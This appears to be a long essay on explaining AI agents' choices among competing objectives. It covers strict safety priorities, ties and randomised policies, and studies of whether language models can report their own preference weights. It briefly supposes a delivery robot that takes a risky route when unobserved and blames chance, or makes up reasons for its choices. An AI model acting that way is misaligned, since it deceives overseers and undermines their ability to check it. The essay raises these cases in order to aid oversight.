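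To answer well, this agent should say which stage decided the comparison. The delivery robot's template would mislead the owner here. If the agent said that C's extra 6 tonnes of zinc were "not worth" the lost copper, the owner would infer that it trades zinc for copper at some rate, but it gives no value to zinc above the minimum.

An agent trained to follow such a rule may also fail to follow it. Standard methods use the Bellman equation to calculate the value of a situation from the situations that can follow it. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this equation does not apply to these objectives. Earlier training methods were rules of thumb without guarantees, and some produced agents that could not reach their goal. An answer that quotes the intended rule may therefore be unfaithful to how the agent chooses.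 One check is to swap the priorities, train again and see whether the behaviour changes to match. *LexiSafe* (2026) reports such a comparison between agents that put avoiding crashes first and agents that put controlling speed first. Both satisfied their top priority before improving on the rest.

Designers often propose giving safety strict priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) works out what this means for an agent's preferences. Standard theory assumes continuity, which means that if p is better than q and q is better than r, some gamble between p and r is exactly as good as q. This implies that an agent would accept a small enough chance of disaster in return for a better outcome. The paper replaces continuity with a "Safety First" axiom, under which any chance of disaster, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe one. No single score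 can represent such preferences. The agent has to compare gambles first by the probability of staying safe, and then by expected reward only when those probabilities are equal.

In their example, an agent at one junction gives up a high reward on the right because the left is safer. At another, where both directions are equally safe, it goes right for the reward. An overseer who asked about only one junction would get a faithful explanation of that choice but would still have a poor idea of the agent's priorities.

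The manager in the Lisbon example found the travel program's weight by raising a fare until the booking changed. With a strict priority, the overseer could raise the reward for the riskier option indefinitely without seeing a switch. But no finite number of tests can distinguish a strict priority from a very large weight. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses that equivalence by capping the value of doing the task well and giving it far less weight than the safety objectives, so that it can never outweigh them.

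Strict priorities can also make an agent too cautious. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) observes that a literal rule against killing might stop a robot from driving at all, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. To find out whether an agent behaves like this, the overseer should choose a foil that is very slightly less safe than the agent's plan and much more useful.

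### When a third option decides

Another rule also chooses B. The agent measures how far each plan falls short of the best available figure for copper and for zinc, then picks the plan whose larger shortfall is smallest.

| Sites available | Best copper and zinc | A's larger shortfall | B's larger shortfall | C's larger shortfall | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 10 and 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 | B |
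| A and B | 10 and 4 | 4 | 6 | | A |
| B and C | 4 and 10 | | 6 | 4 | C |

B wins when all three sites are available but loses when compared with either A or C alone. Without C, the best zinc figure is B's 4 tonnes, so A is only 4 tonnes short on zinc, while B is still 6 tonnes short on copper.

Qiu and colleagues recommend a version of this rule, called Tchebycheff scalarization, that multiplies each shortfall by a weight. Varying the weights lets a designer reach every Pareto-optimal policy, including those that weighted sums miss. When all three sites are available, the agent chooses B if the weight on copper is between 0.375 and 0.625. So an owner who knew the rule could still learn about the weights from the agent's refusals.

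The question "Why B rather than A?" is harder to answer here. The agent could say that B's larger shortfall is 6 and A's is 10, but A's is 10 only because C is available. C's availability settles the choice, but C is available whichever site the agent picks. Its availability is therefore not a difference between A and B, and a strict reading of Lipton's condition excludes it. The fuller form of answer that Gijsbers proposed can include it, by saying that the agent chose B rather than A because C was available rather than unavailable.

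The owner can discover this kind of dependence by removing one option at a time and rerunning the agent. But a planner that answered "Why B rather than A?" by planning again with only those two sites would choose A and appear to contradict itself.

The owner needs to distinguish leaving an option out of a comparison from removing it altogether, as the philosopher Justin Snedegar does in *Contrastive Reasons and Promotion* (2013). Snedegar imagines someone who wants to pick the brightest of several colours, where colour A looks brighter than B only when C is also present. Someone comparing only A and B will still see A as brighter as long as C stays in view.

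Because the agent's choice between A and B depends on which other options are listed, other people can influence it. Someone who wanted it to choose B over A could add C to the list without intending anyone to mine there. A designer can prevent this by measuring shortfalls from a fixed target. With a target of 10 tonnes of each mineral, B beats A whether or not C is available.

### Reasons that hold only against some alternatives

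Even when the available options stay the same, a fact may count in favour of an action compared with one alternative but not another. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's example is a friend's birthday, which is a reason to bake a chocolate cake rather than no cake, but not rather than a lemon cake. He concludes that a fact is a reason for an action only relative to some alternatives, a view called contrastivism about reasons.

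In *Reason Claims and Contrastivism about Reasons*, Snedegar accepts the conclusion but thinks the cake example is too weak to establish it. An opponent can say that "a reason for A rather than B" just means a reason for A and a reason against B. The birthday is a reason for both cakes and against neither, so the example poses no difficulty for the opponent.

Snedegar's example is someone who lives twenty miles from campus and doesn't want to arrive worn out. The distance is a reason to drive rather than cycle, and a reason to cycle rather than run. A contrastivist can accept both comparisons as they stand. Snedegar finds it implausible that the same wish not to get tired would make the distance both a reason for cycling and a reason against it, as the opponent's reading implies.

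The opponent might answer that the distance is simply a stronger reason to drive than to cycle. Snedegar objects that "rather than" doesn't mean anything like "more strongly than" elsewhere in English. The objection is weak for planners. A planner that gives every plan a weighted score fits the opponent's description well, since a plan's score doesn't depend on which plan it is compared with.

Contrastivism also has to avoid a kind of intransitivity. If the benefit of exercise is a reason to jog to a café rather than walk, and to walk rather than drive, it should also be a reason to jog rather than drive. But this doesn't follow if reasons relative to different alternatives are independent of each other.

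Snedegar's solution ties reasons to objectives. A fact is a reason for an option in a set if it explains why that option serves some objective better than all the others do. It is a reason against the option if it explains why another option in the set serves some objective better. Each objective ranks the options in a single order, so reasons from the same objective can't be intransitive in this way.

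The guarantee does not hold when the reasons come from different objectives. If an agent prefers one plan to a second because of its zinc, and the second to a third because of its copper, it is possible that neither mineral favours the first plan over the third. An overseer should not combine the two answers to explain why the agent would prefer the first plan to the third.

On Snedegar's definitions, zinc provides a reason for B rather than A, and copper provides a reason for B rather than C. Out of all three plans, however, copper provides a reason for A and zinc a reason for C. Neither provides a reason for B, and both provide reasons against it. The mine's owner therefore hears a good reason for B when asking about it against either other plan alone, but there is none when all three are compared.

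B may still be the right choice. Snedegar's definitions leave open how much each reason weighs, and Lillehammer (2017) notes in a review that Snedegar's later book, *Contrastive Reasons*, has no account of how important each objective is. The agent might also have another objective that B serves best, such as making the smaller of the two yields as large as possible, on which B scores 4 and the other plans score 0. The owner can check for such an objective by asking why the agent chose B out of all three plans. An agent that chose B for its balance should be able to give that reason, while one that is merely defending its choice may only repeat the two pairwise answers.

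### Justifying a preference by small swaps

People find it hard to compare plans that differ on many objectives. Researchers in multi-criteria decision analysis, the study of choices with several objectives, have developed a way to split such a comparison into steps. In *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015), Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues build a chain of imaginary options between the better option and the worse one. Each step trades a loss on one objective for a gain on another and keeps everything else the same.

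In their example, a business is choosing between two offices:

| | Commute | Gym | Size | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred office | 45 minutes | No | 450 m² | €5,000 |
| Imaginary office | 15 minutes | No | 450 m² | €12,500 |
| Rejected office | 15 minutes | Yes | 180 m² | €12,500 |

The preferred office is better than the imaginary one because the lower cost matters more than the shorter commute. The imaginary office is better than the rejected one because the extra space matters more than the gym.

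Every step has to follow from comparisons that the person has already made. An overseer could therefore use the method to check whether an agent's choice follows from the overseer's own judgements. If it does, the steps justify the choice but do not show how the agent made it.

Sometimes there is no chain. Belahcene and colleagues prove that if the person's comparisons involve only two levels of each objective, such as a high and a low cost, a chain exists if and only if each drawback of the preferred option can be paired with a different advantage that outweighs it alone. For example, the business's comparisons also imply that it would accept the high cost to get a short commute, a gym and a large office together. But the cost outweighs each of these advantages separately, so one-for-one swaps can't explain the preference. With three or more objectives and finer scales, even the shortest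 chain can be arbitrarily long.

*Shedding Light on Explainability of Decisions Stemming from Additive Decision Models* (Ouerdane, 2026) describes how to explain more preferences by letting one advantage offset several drawbacks, or several advantages offset one drawback. In one example, a program compares the weighted grades of two candidates. The better candidate leads by 126 points in biology, 40 in forensic pathology and 36 in genetics, and trails by 70 in chemistry, 60 in diagnosis and 54 in epidemiology. Neither forensic pathology nor genetics outweighs any drawback alone, so the three drawbacks can't be offset one for one. But biology outweighs diagnosis and epidemiology together, by 126 to 114, and the other two advantages together outweigh chemistry, by 76 to 70. In tests on synthetic data, steps like these could explain more than 90% of preferences.

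If the person has made too few comparisons to support a chain, a program can guess the missing steps. *Questionable Stepwise Explanations for a Robust Additive Preference Model* allows steps that are consistent with what the person has said but don't follow from it. Ouerdane's example is telling someone that they "might prefer" a hotel without breakfast near the city to a distant one with breakfast. An overseer should treat such a step as a question, because the justification fails if the answer is no.

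If the mining agent adds the square roots of the tonnages, swaps can make sense of its choice. The chain from B to A could run through imaginary sites with 5 tonnes of copper and 3 of zinc, then 6 and 2, then 8 and 1. The score falls at every step, from 4 to about 3.97, 3.86, 3.83 and 3.16. This shows the owner that the agent would not give up the fourth tonne of zinc for one more tonne of copper, or the last tonne of zinc for two. An owner who disagrees with one of these refusals has found a difference in priorities, although they might still prefer B to A overall.

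Belahcene and colleagues' method assumes that the value of a swap does not depend on the other objectives. The rule based on the largest shortfall violates this assumption. If the mine also produced lead, and lead were further below its best figure than copper or zinc, the agent would be indifferent to small swaps between copper and zinc. The owner therefore could not reuse a swap the agent had accepted at one site to explain its choice at another.

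## Ties, incomparable options and random choices

The mining agent could have had a good reason for choosing site B, even though no weighted sum would have picked it. Sometimes an agent has no such reason. The fact and the foil may be tied or incomparable, or the agent's policy may choose between them at random. "Why P rather than Q?" can still have an answer, because something caused the choice, but that cause may not be a reason for preferring P.

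### Picking between tied options

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing in a 1977 paper. Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing* that we choose when our preferences determine which option we take, and pick when we are indifferent and take one anyway. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a bowl of identical sweets from which a guest may take only one. The guest has a reason to take a sweet rather than none, but no reason to take this sweet rather than that one.

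The delivery robot's main route takes 15 minutes with 0.4 expected collisions, and its detour takes 25 minutes with 0.2. If each collision counts as 50 minutes, both routes score 35. Suppose the program breaks ties by choosing the route listed first, which is the main route. "Because it came first" is then a true answer to "Why the main route rather than the detour?" It meets Lipton's difference condition, since the detour did not come first, and rerunning the program with the list reversed would confirm it. But coming first is no reason to prefer a route. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, makes the general point that all human behaviour has causes, which we can usually, but not always, describe as reasons.

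An honest robot would say that the routes tied and that it took the first on the list. The overseer would learn more from this than from a refusal of the detour, because a tie shows that the robot counts a collision as exactly 50 minutes of delay, while a refusal shows only that it counts one as at most 50. If the robot instead said that the detour's extra safety was "not worth" the delay, the overseer would think it preferred the main route. If the list had been reversed, the robot would have taken the detour and said that the extra safety was worth the delay.

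Ullmann-Margalit points out that picking need not be trivial, because it is defined by balanced preferences, however much is at stake. A robot that always breaks ties by list order may pass the same person's office every day. If a travel program breaks ties this way, whoever orders the list of flights has some control over the bookings. An invented reason for the program's choice would hide this from the overseer, who might otherwise ask why the program breaks ties by list order rather than at random.

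### When neither option is better and they are not equal

Some choices resemble ties but respond differently to a small change. Chang, in *Hard Choices*, imagines someone who tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and finds that neither tastes better. Whipped cream improves the pie. If the plain pie and the sorbet had been equally tasty, the improved pie would now have to taste better than the sorbet, yet the person may still find that neither does. Chang calls this the small-improvement argument:

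1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B, so they are not equally good.

Chang concludes that such options are "on a par". They are comparable, and there is a real difference in value between them, but it favours neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes a further argument in support. It uses a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang holds that a small step in one respect can't turn comparable artists into incomparable ones, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too.

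Others think these cases are only vague. It may be indeterminate whether the pie is at least as good as the sorbet, just as some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. Espinoza objects in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument does not distinguish incomparability from this kind of vagueness. Still others think one option is better, or the two are equal, and that we just don't know which.

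Chang replies to the appeal to ignorance that people have authority over what tastes better to them now, so the person with the sorbet is not missing any information. Chang replies to the appeal to vagueness that if hard choices were vague, we could settle them arbitrarily, so vagueness does not explain why they are hard. This second reply is less convincing, because someone who thinks that hard choices are vague may be happy to settle them arbitrarily.

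This dispute is hard to resolve by observing an agent. Suppose the delivery robot's designer can't decide on one weight and gives the robot a range, from 40 to 60 minutes per collision. The robot ranks one route above another only if the first route scores lower at every weight in the range.

| Route | Minutes | Expected collisions | Score at 40 | Score at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main route | 15 | 0.4 | 31 | 39 |
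| Detour | 25 | 0.2 | 33 | 37 |
| Improved detour | 24 | 0.2 | 32 | 36 |

The robot ranks the improved detour above the original, but doesn't rank either detour against the main route. This is the pattern in Chang's argument. However, the range could stand for parity, for a vague idea of how bad a collision is, or for the designer's ignorance of the right figure. The robot would behave the same way in all three cases.

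### What the agent should do, and what it should say

The next step depends on the interpretation. If the designer doesn't know the right weight, it may be worth finding out how much damage collisions cause, but if the problem is vagueness, someone can just choose a figure.

If the routes are incomparable, Chang thinks that reason gives no guidance on which to take, and that a person can only "plump" for one. The encyclopedia describes a more permissive standard from the economist Amartya Sen, under which an option is justified if no alternative is better. Under that standard, the robot may take either route.

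Chang says that when options are on a par, people can commit to one. For example, someone torn between law and philosophy can commit to the financial security of a legal career, and so create a new reason to become a lawyer. Or they can drift into law without committing to anything. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that fully autonomous robots cannot create reasons by committing. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, thinks an agent would have to modify its own objectives to resolve such a choice without picking arbitrarily. An overseer testing those objectives has good reason not to want the agent to change them.

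In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines should recognise hard choices so that people can make them. Chang would let a machine toss a coin when its options are uncertain, incomparable or indeterminate, but not when they are on a par. This restriction is hard to reconcile with *Hard Choices*, which treats drifting as rational because it does not go against any of the person's reasons, since a coin toss does not go against them either. An overseer may still want to make the decision, whichever theory is right. Asking a person is practical for a delivery that can wait, but not for a self-driving car that selects a new path at every moment.

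Most planners cannot recognise a hard choice. Wang points out that a weighted sum always either ranks two options or makes them tie. Searching for Pareto-optimal options doesn't help, because it can't distinguish a hard choice from an easy one or from a tie. For example, the search would keep both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake if each were better on some objective.

Suppose the designer arbitrarily picks 45 from the range of weights. The main route then scores 33 and the detour 34, so the robot can faithfully say that it preferred the main route. But the designer had no better reason to pick 45 than 55, which would have reversed the preference. Wang notes that engineers set the weights in self-driving cars through test scenarios, and that nobody claims these weights are defensible ethical judgements. A faithful answer can therefore make a tradeoff sound more settled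 than it was for the people who set it.

A robot that keeps the whole range should say that neither route was better throughout it, and then say how it picked one. It should not cite the 10 minutes it saved, because it had already counted them when it failed to rank the routes. Chang makes a similar objection to Joseph Raz, who suggested that wanting a pear could make it rational to choose the pear over an incomparable banana. She argues that Raz either counts the want twice, if it was part of the original comparison, or changes the question, if it was not.

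An agent can explain each of its choices truthfully and still make a bad sequence of choices. Suppose the robot plans to take the improved detour, switches to the main route, and then switches to the original detour. It can truthfully say of each switch that the new route was no worse than the old one, but it ends up with a route that takes a minute longer than its first plan and is no safer. The encyclopedia describes the same problem with someone who moves between legal and musical careers. An overseer can detect the problem by asking why the robot chose the last plan rather than the first. As a remedy, the philosopher John Broome suggests treating the earlier choice as binding unless the agent disowns it. The robot could then answer that it kept to the main route because it had already chosen that route.

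### A policy that tosses a coin

Suppose a robot makes the same delivery every day. The fast route takes 10 minutes with 1.0 expected collisions, and the slow route takes 20 minutes with none. The robot has to minimise its average time while averaging no more than 0.5 collisions per trip.

| Share of trips by the fast route | Average minutes | Average collisions | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
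| 0% | 20 | 0 | Yes |
| 20% | 18 | 0.2 | Yes |
| 50% | 15 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 80% | 12 | 0.8 | No |
| 100% | 10 | 1.0 | No |

If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, it averages 20 − 10p minutes and p collisions. More fast trips save time, so the best policy sets p at the limit of 0.5. Each morning the robot draws a random number between 0 and 1 and takes the fast route if the number is below 0.5.

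The robot's objectives don't explain why it took the fast route today rather than the slow one, because they were the same yesterday, when it took the slow route. They do explain why it takes each route half the time. If the overseer asks why it doesn't take the fast route 80% of the time, the robot can answer that this would cause 0.8 collisions per trip. If the overseer asks why it doesn't take the fast route only 20% of the time, it can answer that this would add 3 minutes to the average trip.

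Planning with limits often produces randomised policies. Sukkerd and colleagues explain that these come from the standard method, linear programming. It calculates how often, on average, the agent should take each action in each situation, and it can assign two actions to the same situation. When they search for foils, they add a yes-or-no variable for each action, which forces the policy to use only one action per situation. They do this for simplicity and because a robot with a single goal to reach will carry out its decisions only once.

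That is sensible for a single delivery, because no one trip will have the average of the two routes. But for a daily delivery, the restriction would rule out the half-and-half policy. If the robot has to take the same route every day, only the slow one stays within the limit, and it takes 5 minutes longer on average. The robot could match the half-and-half averages without randomness by alternating between the routes. The simple answer to "Why the fast route today?" would then be that the robot took the slow one yesterday.

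### Can anything explain a chance outcome?

Philosophers disagree about whether a question like "Why the fast route today?" has an answer when the agent chose at random. Carl Hempel held that a hypothesis can explain an event only if it gives the event a probability above one half. Wesley Salmon disagreed, and Sober sides with him in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, using an example from genetics. If two parents each carry one copy of gene variant A and one of variant B, this explains why their child has two copies of A, although the probability was only a quarter.

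Contrastive questions about random outcomes are harder to answer. Suppose an urn holds one green ball for every four red ones, and someone draws a green ball. Salmon thinks the contents of the urn explain why the ball was green, but not why it was green rather than red, and takes this as evidence that not every explanation has a foil. Sober replies that this explanation does have a foil, because the contents explain why the ball was green rather than purple.

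Christopher Hitchcock also thinks that contrastive explanation is compatible with chance. As Sober reports the view, we take for granted that either the fact or the foil occurred, and a factor is relevant if it changes the probability that the fact occurred rather than the foil. The collision limit is relevant by this standard, because if it had been 0.2 instead of 0.5, the robot would have taken the fast route with a probability of only 20%.

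Sober objects that relevance is not enough. The limit also changes the probability of the slow route, so it does not distinguish the fact from the foil. Sober requires an explanation to describe what caused the fact and prevented the foil, and to give the fact a higher probability than the foil. A coin's fairness therefore can't explain why it landed heads rather than tails. If 1,000 draws from the urn produce 795 red balls and 205 green ones, the urn's contents explain why each of the 795 was red rather than green, but not why any of the 205 was green rather than red.

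By Sober's standard, the half-and-half policy never explains why the robot took one route rather than the other. If the limit were 0.8, the policy would explain why the robot took the fast route on fast days, but not why it took the slow route on slow days. Sober's standard suits an overseer better than Hitchcock's does, because it rules out a reason the robot could give equally well whichever way the draw went.

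The result of the draw, however, can explain the choice. In another of Sober's examples, two gang members toss a coin to decide which of them will rob a bank. The coin's fairness doesn't explain why it landed heads, but its landing heads explains why Willy rather than Sue robbed the bank. Similarly, the robot can say that it took the fast route because today's number was 0.37, and that it would have taken the slow one if the number had been 0.5 or higher. This contrastive answer is faithful, but it doesn't show how the robot weighs time against collisions.

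### Language models that sample their output

Agents built on language models often choose partly by chance. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Suppose an agent is about to name a route, "slow" has a probability of 60% and "fast" has 40%, and the draw produces "fast".

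By Sober's standard, these probabilities explain why the agent took the fast route rather than one through a locked door, which had almost no probability under the model. They do not explain why it took the fast route rather than the slow one, because the slow one was more probable. If the draw had produced "slow", they would have explained the choice of the slow route over the fast one, but only weakly. Sober suggests measuring the strength of such an explanation by the difference between the two probabilities, which here is 0.2 out of a possible 1.

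The explanation is more complicated if the model writes out its reasoning first. A randomly chosen word early on might lead it to discuss the deadline instead of the obstacles, making "fast" almost certain. The written reasoning may explain why the agent chose the fast route rather than the slow one, but the agent's priorities may not explain why it wrote that reasoning rather than a case for the slow route.

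An overseer can measure how much chance mattered by running the agent many times without changing anything. If the agent takes the fast route in 98 runs out of 100, asking about one run is close to asking about the policy. If it does so in only 40, an explanation of one choice could give a very misleading picture of the agent. The overseer could also make the program always take the most likely token, but that would test a different policy from the one in use.

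An even split does not show that the options tie. To test for a tie, the overseer can improve one option slightly and run the agent again. If the options were tied for the agent, it should now take the improved one nearly every time. If the split hardly changes, the agent may not rank the options, or it may be insensitive to small differences.

### Moving the question to the policy

A natural response is for the overseer to ask about the policy instead of single outcomes. Caspar Hare's puzzle about risky choices, which the encyclopedia describes, supports this. Suppose the robot that doesn't rank the main route against the detour can shorten either by a minute. Under plan X, it takes the shortened main route if a coin lands heads and the shortened detour if it lands tails. Under plan Y, it takes the original detour on heads and the original main route on tails.

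Whether the coin lands heads or tails, the robot doesn't rank X's route above Y's. But both plans average 0.3 collisions, and X averages 19 minutes to Y's 20. The shorter average time is a good answer to "Why X rather than Y?" for the plans as a whole, although the question has no good answer for heads or tails alone. Hare's puzzle is that comparing the routes for each coin result and comparing the plans' averages both seem right. For an overseer judging a robot that makes many deliveries, the averages seem the better guide.

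The response works less well when nobody selected the policy for a reason. The delivery robot can explain why it divides its trips equally because a planner calculated that division from a limit. A language model's probabilities of 60% and 40% came from its training, and perhaps no objective explains why they are not 80% and 20%. The overseer can still ask about the procedure, such as why the program draws a token at random rather than taking the most likely one. Variety is a good reason to draw at random when the model is writing stories, but a poor one when it is choosing a route past obstacles.

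A policy can also tie with its alternatives. If the robot had no collision limit and counted a collision as 10 minutes, every mixture of the two routes would score 20, and "Why half and half rather than 80 to 20?" would have no answer in its objectives either. The useful question would then be why the robot picked for itself instead of asking someone. Stone lists deferring, picking, randomising and judging as ways to decide when reasons don't settle a choice.

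Finally, an agent with a random policy can attribute any single choice to chance. A robot that took the fast route whenever its overseer was away could say each time that it had picked the route at random. A fair draw would produce 15 or more fast trips out of 20 only about 2% of the time, so the record might expose the robot. But it could also take the fast route on exactly half the days and still choose which days. The robot should therefore record each random number before it acts, using a generator it can't influence, so that the overseer can check the number against the route.

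The person who has just been hit by the robot is still entitled to know why it took the fast route today. An honest robot would say that a random draw selected the route, that nothing about today favoured it, and that the policy allows an average of 0.5 collisions per trip. Given this answer, the person may well object to the policy itself, because it exposes people to collisions by lottery.

Suppose the robot invents reasons instead. On Monday it takes the fast route and says that avoiding a collision was not worth 10 minutes. On Tuesday it takes the slow route and says that saving 10 minutes was not worth a collision. An overseer who heard only Monday's answer would conclude that the robot treats a collision as no worse than a 10-minute delay, and one who heard both would conclude that it treats them as equally bad. But if the slow route took 40 minutes, the same limit on collisions would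 still produce a half-and-half policy, and the same reasoning would equate a collision with a 30-minute delay. The figure depends on the length of the routes, not on how bad anyone thinks a collision is. An overseer who wants fewer collisions has to lower the limit, which the robot mentions in neither answer.

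## Language models asked to report the weights behind their choices

An overseer who doubts the delivery robot's explanations can look up the weight it gives to collisions, because its designer wrote that weight into a formula. A language model has no such formula. Training adjusts billions of numerical parameters, and no single one records how the model weighs price against comfort when it books a hotel.

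An overseer can still estimate a model's weights from its behaviour. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) did this for Google's Gemini 2.0, which scored how well candidates with randomly varied profiles matched a job. A weighted sum of the candidates' attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores. But this method takes many controlled cases, and asking the model for its weights would be much quicker.

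A model's reported weights are hard to check. A model that reports a preference for quiet flats may just be repeating what most people prefer. If its choices also follow what most people prefer, the report will match them even if the model has no access to how it chooses.

### Weights that nobody could guess

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, got around this problem by giving models preferences that common sense could not predict. They used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, and proceeded in five steps:

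1. They invented 100 choosers, each with a different kind of decision to make. Macbeth chooses between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differ on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height.
2. For each chooser, they drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.
3. They trained the models on 50 choices by each chooser, 5,000 in all. The chooser always took the option with the higher weighted sum, but the weights themselves never appeared in the training data.
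4. They had the models make 50 new choices for each chooser, and calculated which weights best fitted those choices.
5. In separate conversations, they showed the models two options and asked how heavily they weighed each attribute, without letting them state a choice.

The separate conversations matter because a model that could see its earlier choices might have worked out the weights from them, as an outside observer could.

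The training changed how the models chose, as intended. The weights fitted to their choices correlated with the random ones at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini. The table shows how well the models' reports correlated with the fitted weights, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

| Reports compared with fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, before any training on the choices | .10 | −.01 |
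| After training on the choices | .54 | .50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |

The original models' reports were close to useless, so common sense can't explain the trained models' success. Still, a correlation of .54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues trained the models further on the correct weights for half of the choosers and tested them on the other half, so the improvement did not come from memorising the answers. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to learned behaviours in general. An auditing program that used its method identified hidden behaviours in 59% of its attempts on 56 test models, compared with 53% for the next best method.

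An overseer of a deployed model is more interested in the preferences it already has. Plunkett and colleagues therefore asked the models to choose on behalf of 100 choosers who had not appeared in the training, such as Jean Valjean buying breakfast cereal. The models' reports of these native weights correlated with their choices at .46 for GPT-4o and .40 for GPT-4o-mini before the training on accurate reports, and at .71 and .70 after it.

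This is encouraging, because the training never covered those decisions. But nobody had randomised the native weights, so common sense could have shaped both the choices and the reports. The training may have made the models better at describing how they choose, or only better at estimating a typical buyer's weights. Such estimates would mislead an overseer whenever a model's priorities were unusual.

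People also do this task imperfectly. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or films and then report their weights on nine attributes. The average correlation was .80 and .86 in two studies of homes, and .57 in a study of films. Around half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute and only had to name it. Excluding them lowered the averages to .75 and .82.

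### A model that chose well and reported badly

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with open models, whose parameters researchers can inspect. They trained Alibaba's model Qwen3 32B on the choices alone and saved copies of it, called checkpoints, during training.

| | Choices match the instilled weights | Reports match the choices |
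|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | .82 | .25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | .92 | .83 |

At the first checkpoint, the model had largely learned what each chooser wanted but could hardly describe it. By the second, its reports were about as accurate as the best human ones, although nobody had trained it to report. An overseer who judged the checkpoints by their choices alone would have seen only a modest improvement and had no reason to trust one checkpoint's explanations more than the other's.

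Other models did worse. Atkinson and colleagues tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and all of them learned to choose well. But the reports of the 4-billion and 8-billion versions were negatively correlated with their choices, so these models tended to report high weights for attributes that counted for little or counted the other way. Atkinson and colleagues don't know why. They also trained Google's Gemma-4 with 15 different settings, and the reports of the models that chose well were either accurate or poor, with nothing in between.

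These results come from models that answered immediately. When Atkinson and colleagues let the Qwen3 checkpoints reason before answering, the early reports stayed fairly accurate. They tested only one series of checkpoints, but the result suggests that an overseer should let a model reason before asking it for its weights.

### Does the report depend on the weights?

Morris and Plunkett (2025) explain in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* how even an accurate report could have no connection to the process it describes. Training on Macbeth's choices might make a model choose small flats for Macbeth and, separately, make it say that Macbeth likes small flats. The report would be true, but it might stay the same if something later changed the model's choices.

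Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt most claims that models can observe their own states. They credit Plunkett and colleagues with strong controls, but point out that the models' reports may reflect stored knowledge. In routine cases, an overseer may not care where an accurate report comes from. But an overseer is especially likely to need an explanation in an unfamiliar situation, where a stored description may no longer apply.

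Atkinson and colleagues call a report grounded if it arises from the process it describes, and they looked for signs of this inside the model. They trained small add-ons in pairs, one for each of the two checkpoints, and both add-ons in a pair learned the choices of the same new chooser. They kept 32 pairs in which both add-ons chose well but only the later checkpoint's add-on reported accurately. Then they estimated how much each part of an add-on contributed to the model's choices and to the numbers in its reports.

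The similarity of the two sets of estimates is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions for both tasks, and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. Atkinson and colleagues also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured the effect on the other. In the faithful models, they needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

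The measure provides information that asking can't, because it does not depend on the report's content. It could in principle be used on a report that nobody can check against behaviour, such as one about how a model would act in a rare emergency. But it requires access to the model's parameters, which a developer has and a customer usually doesn't.

The similarity score is not yet a test for a single model. The faithful models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so a faithful model one standard deviation below average would score the same as a typical unfaithful model. The comparison is also confounded. All the faithful models were built on the later checkpoint and all the unfaithful ones on the earlier, so the difference in similarity could come from something else that changed between the two. A further test avoids this confound by comparing 100 choosers within the earlier checkpoint,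 which described some choosers much better than others. In that test, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was only about .20, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero.

### How a wrong weight becomes a wrong answer

Suppose a language model books an employee the hotel with the lowest total of price, noise and distance from the meeting, counting each decibel as £2 and each kilometre as £80. When the overseer asks for its weights, it correctly reports £2 per decibel but says £20 per kilometre.

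| Hotel | Price | Noise | Distance | Total at £80 a km (actual) | Total at £20 a km (reported) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booked | £150 | 60 dB | 1 km | £350 | £290 |
| A | £180 | 50 dB | 1 km | £360 | £300 |
| B | £180 | 40 dB | 2 km | £420 | £300 |
| C | £110 | 60 dB | 2 km | £390 | £270 |

If the overseer asks, "Why the booked hotel rather than A?", the mistake doesn't affect the answer. Both hotels are 1 km away, so the weight on distance makes no difference. The booked hotel is £30 cheaper and its extra noise counts as £20, so the model could correctly answer that the saving outweighed the noise.

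The answer about B is wrong in a way that is hard to notice. The booked hotel is £30 cheaper and a kilometre nearer, but 20 decibels noisier. According to the reported weights, price was the main reason, counting for £30 against £20 for distance. In fact distance counted for £80. Both reasons meet Lipton's difference condition, because the booked hotel really was cheaper and nearer. But an overseer who believed the reported weights would wrongly expect the model to switch to B if B cut its price to £150.

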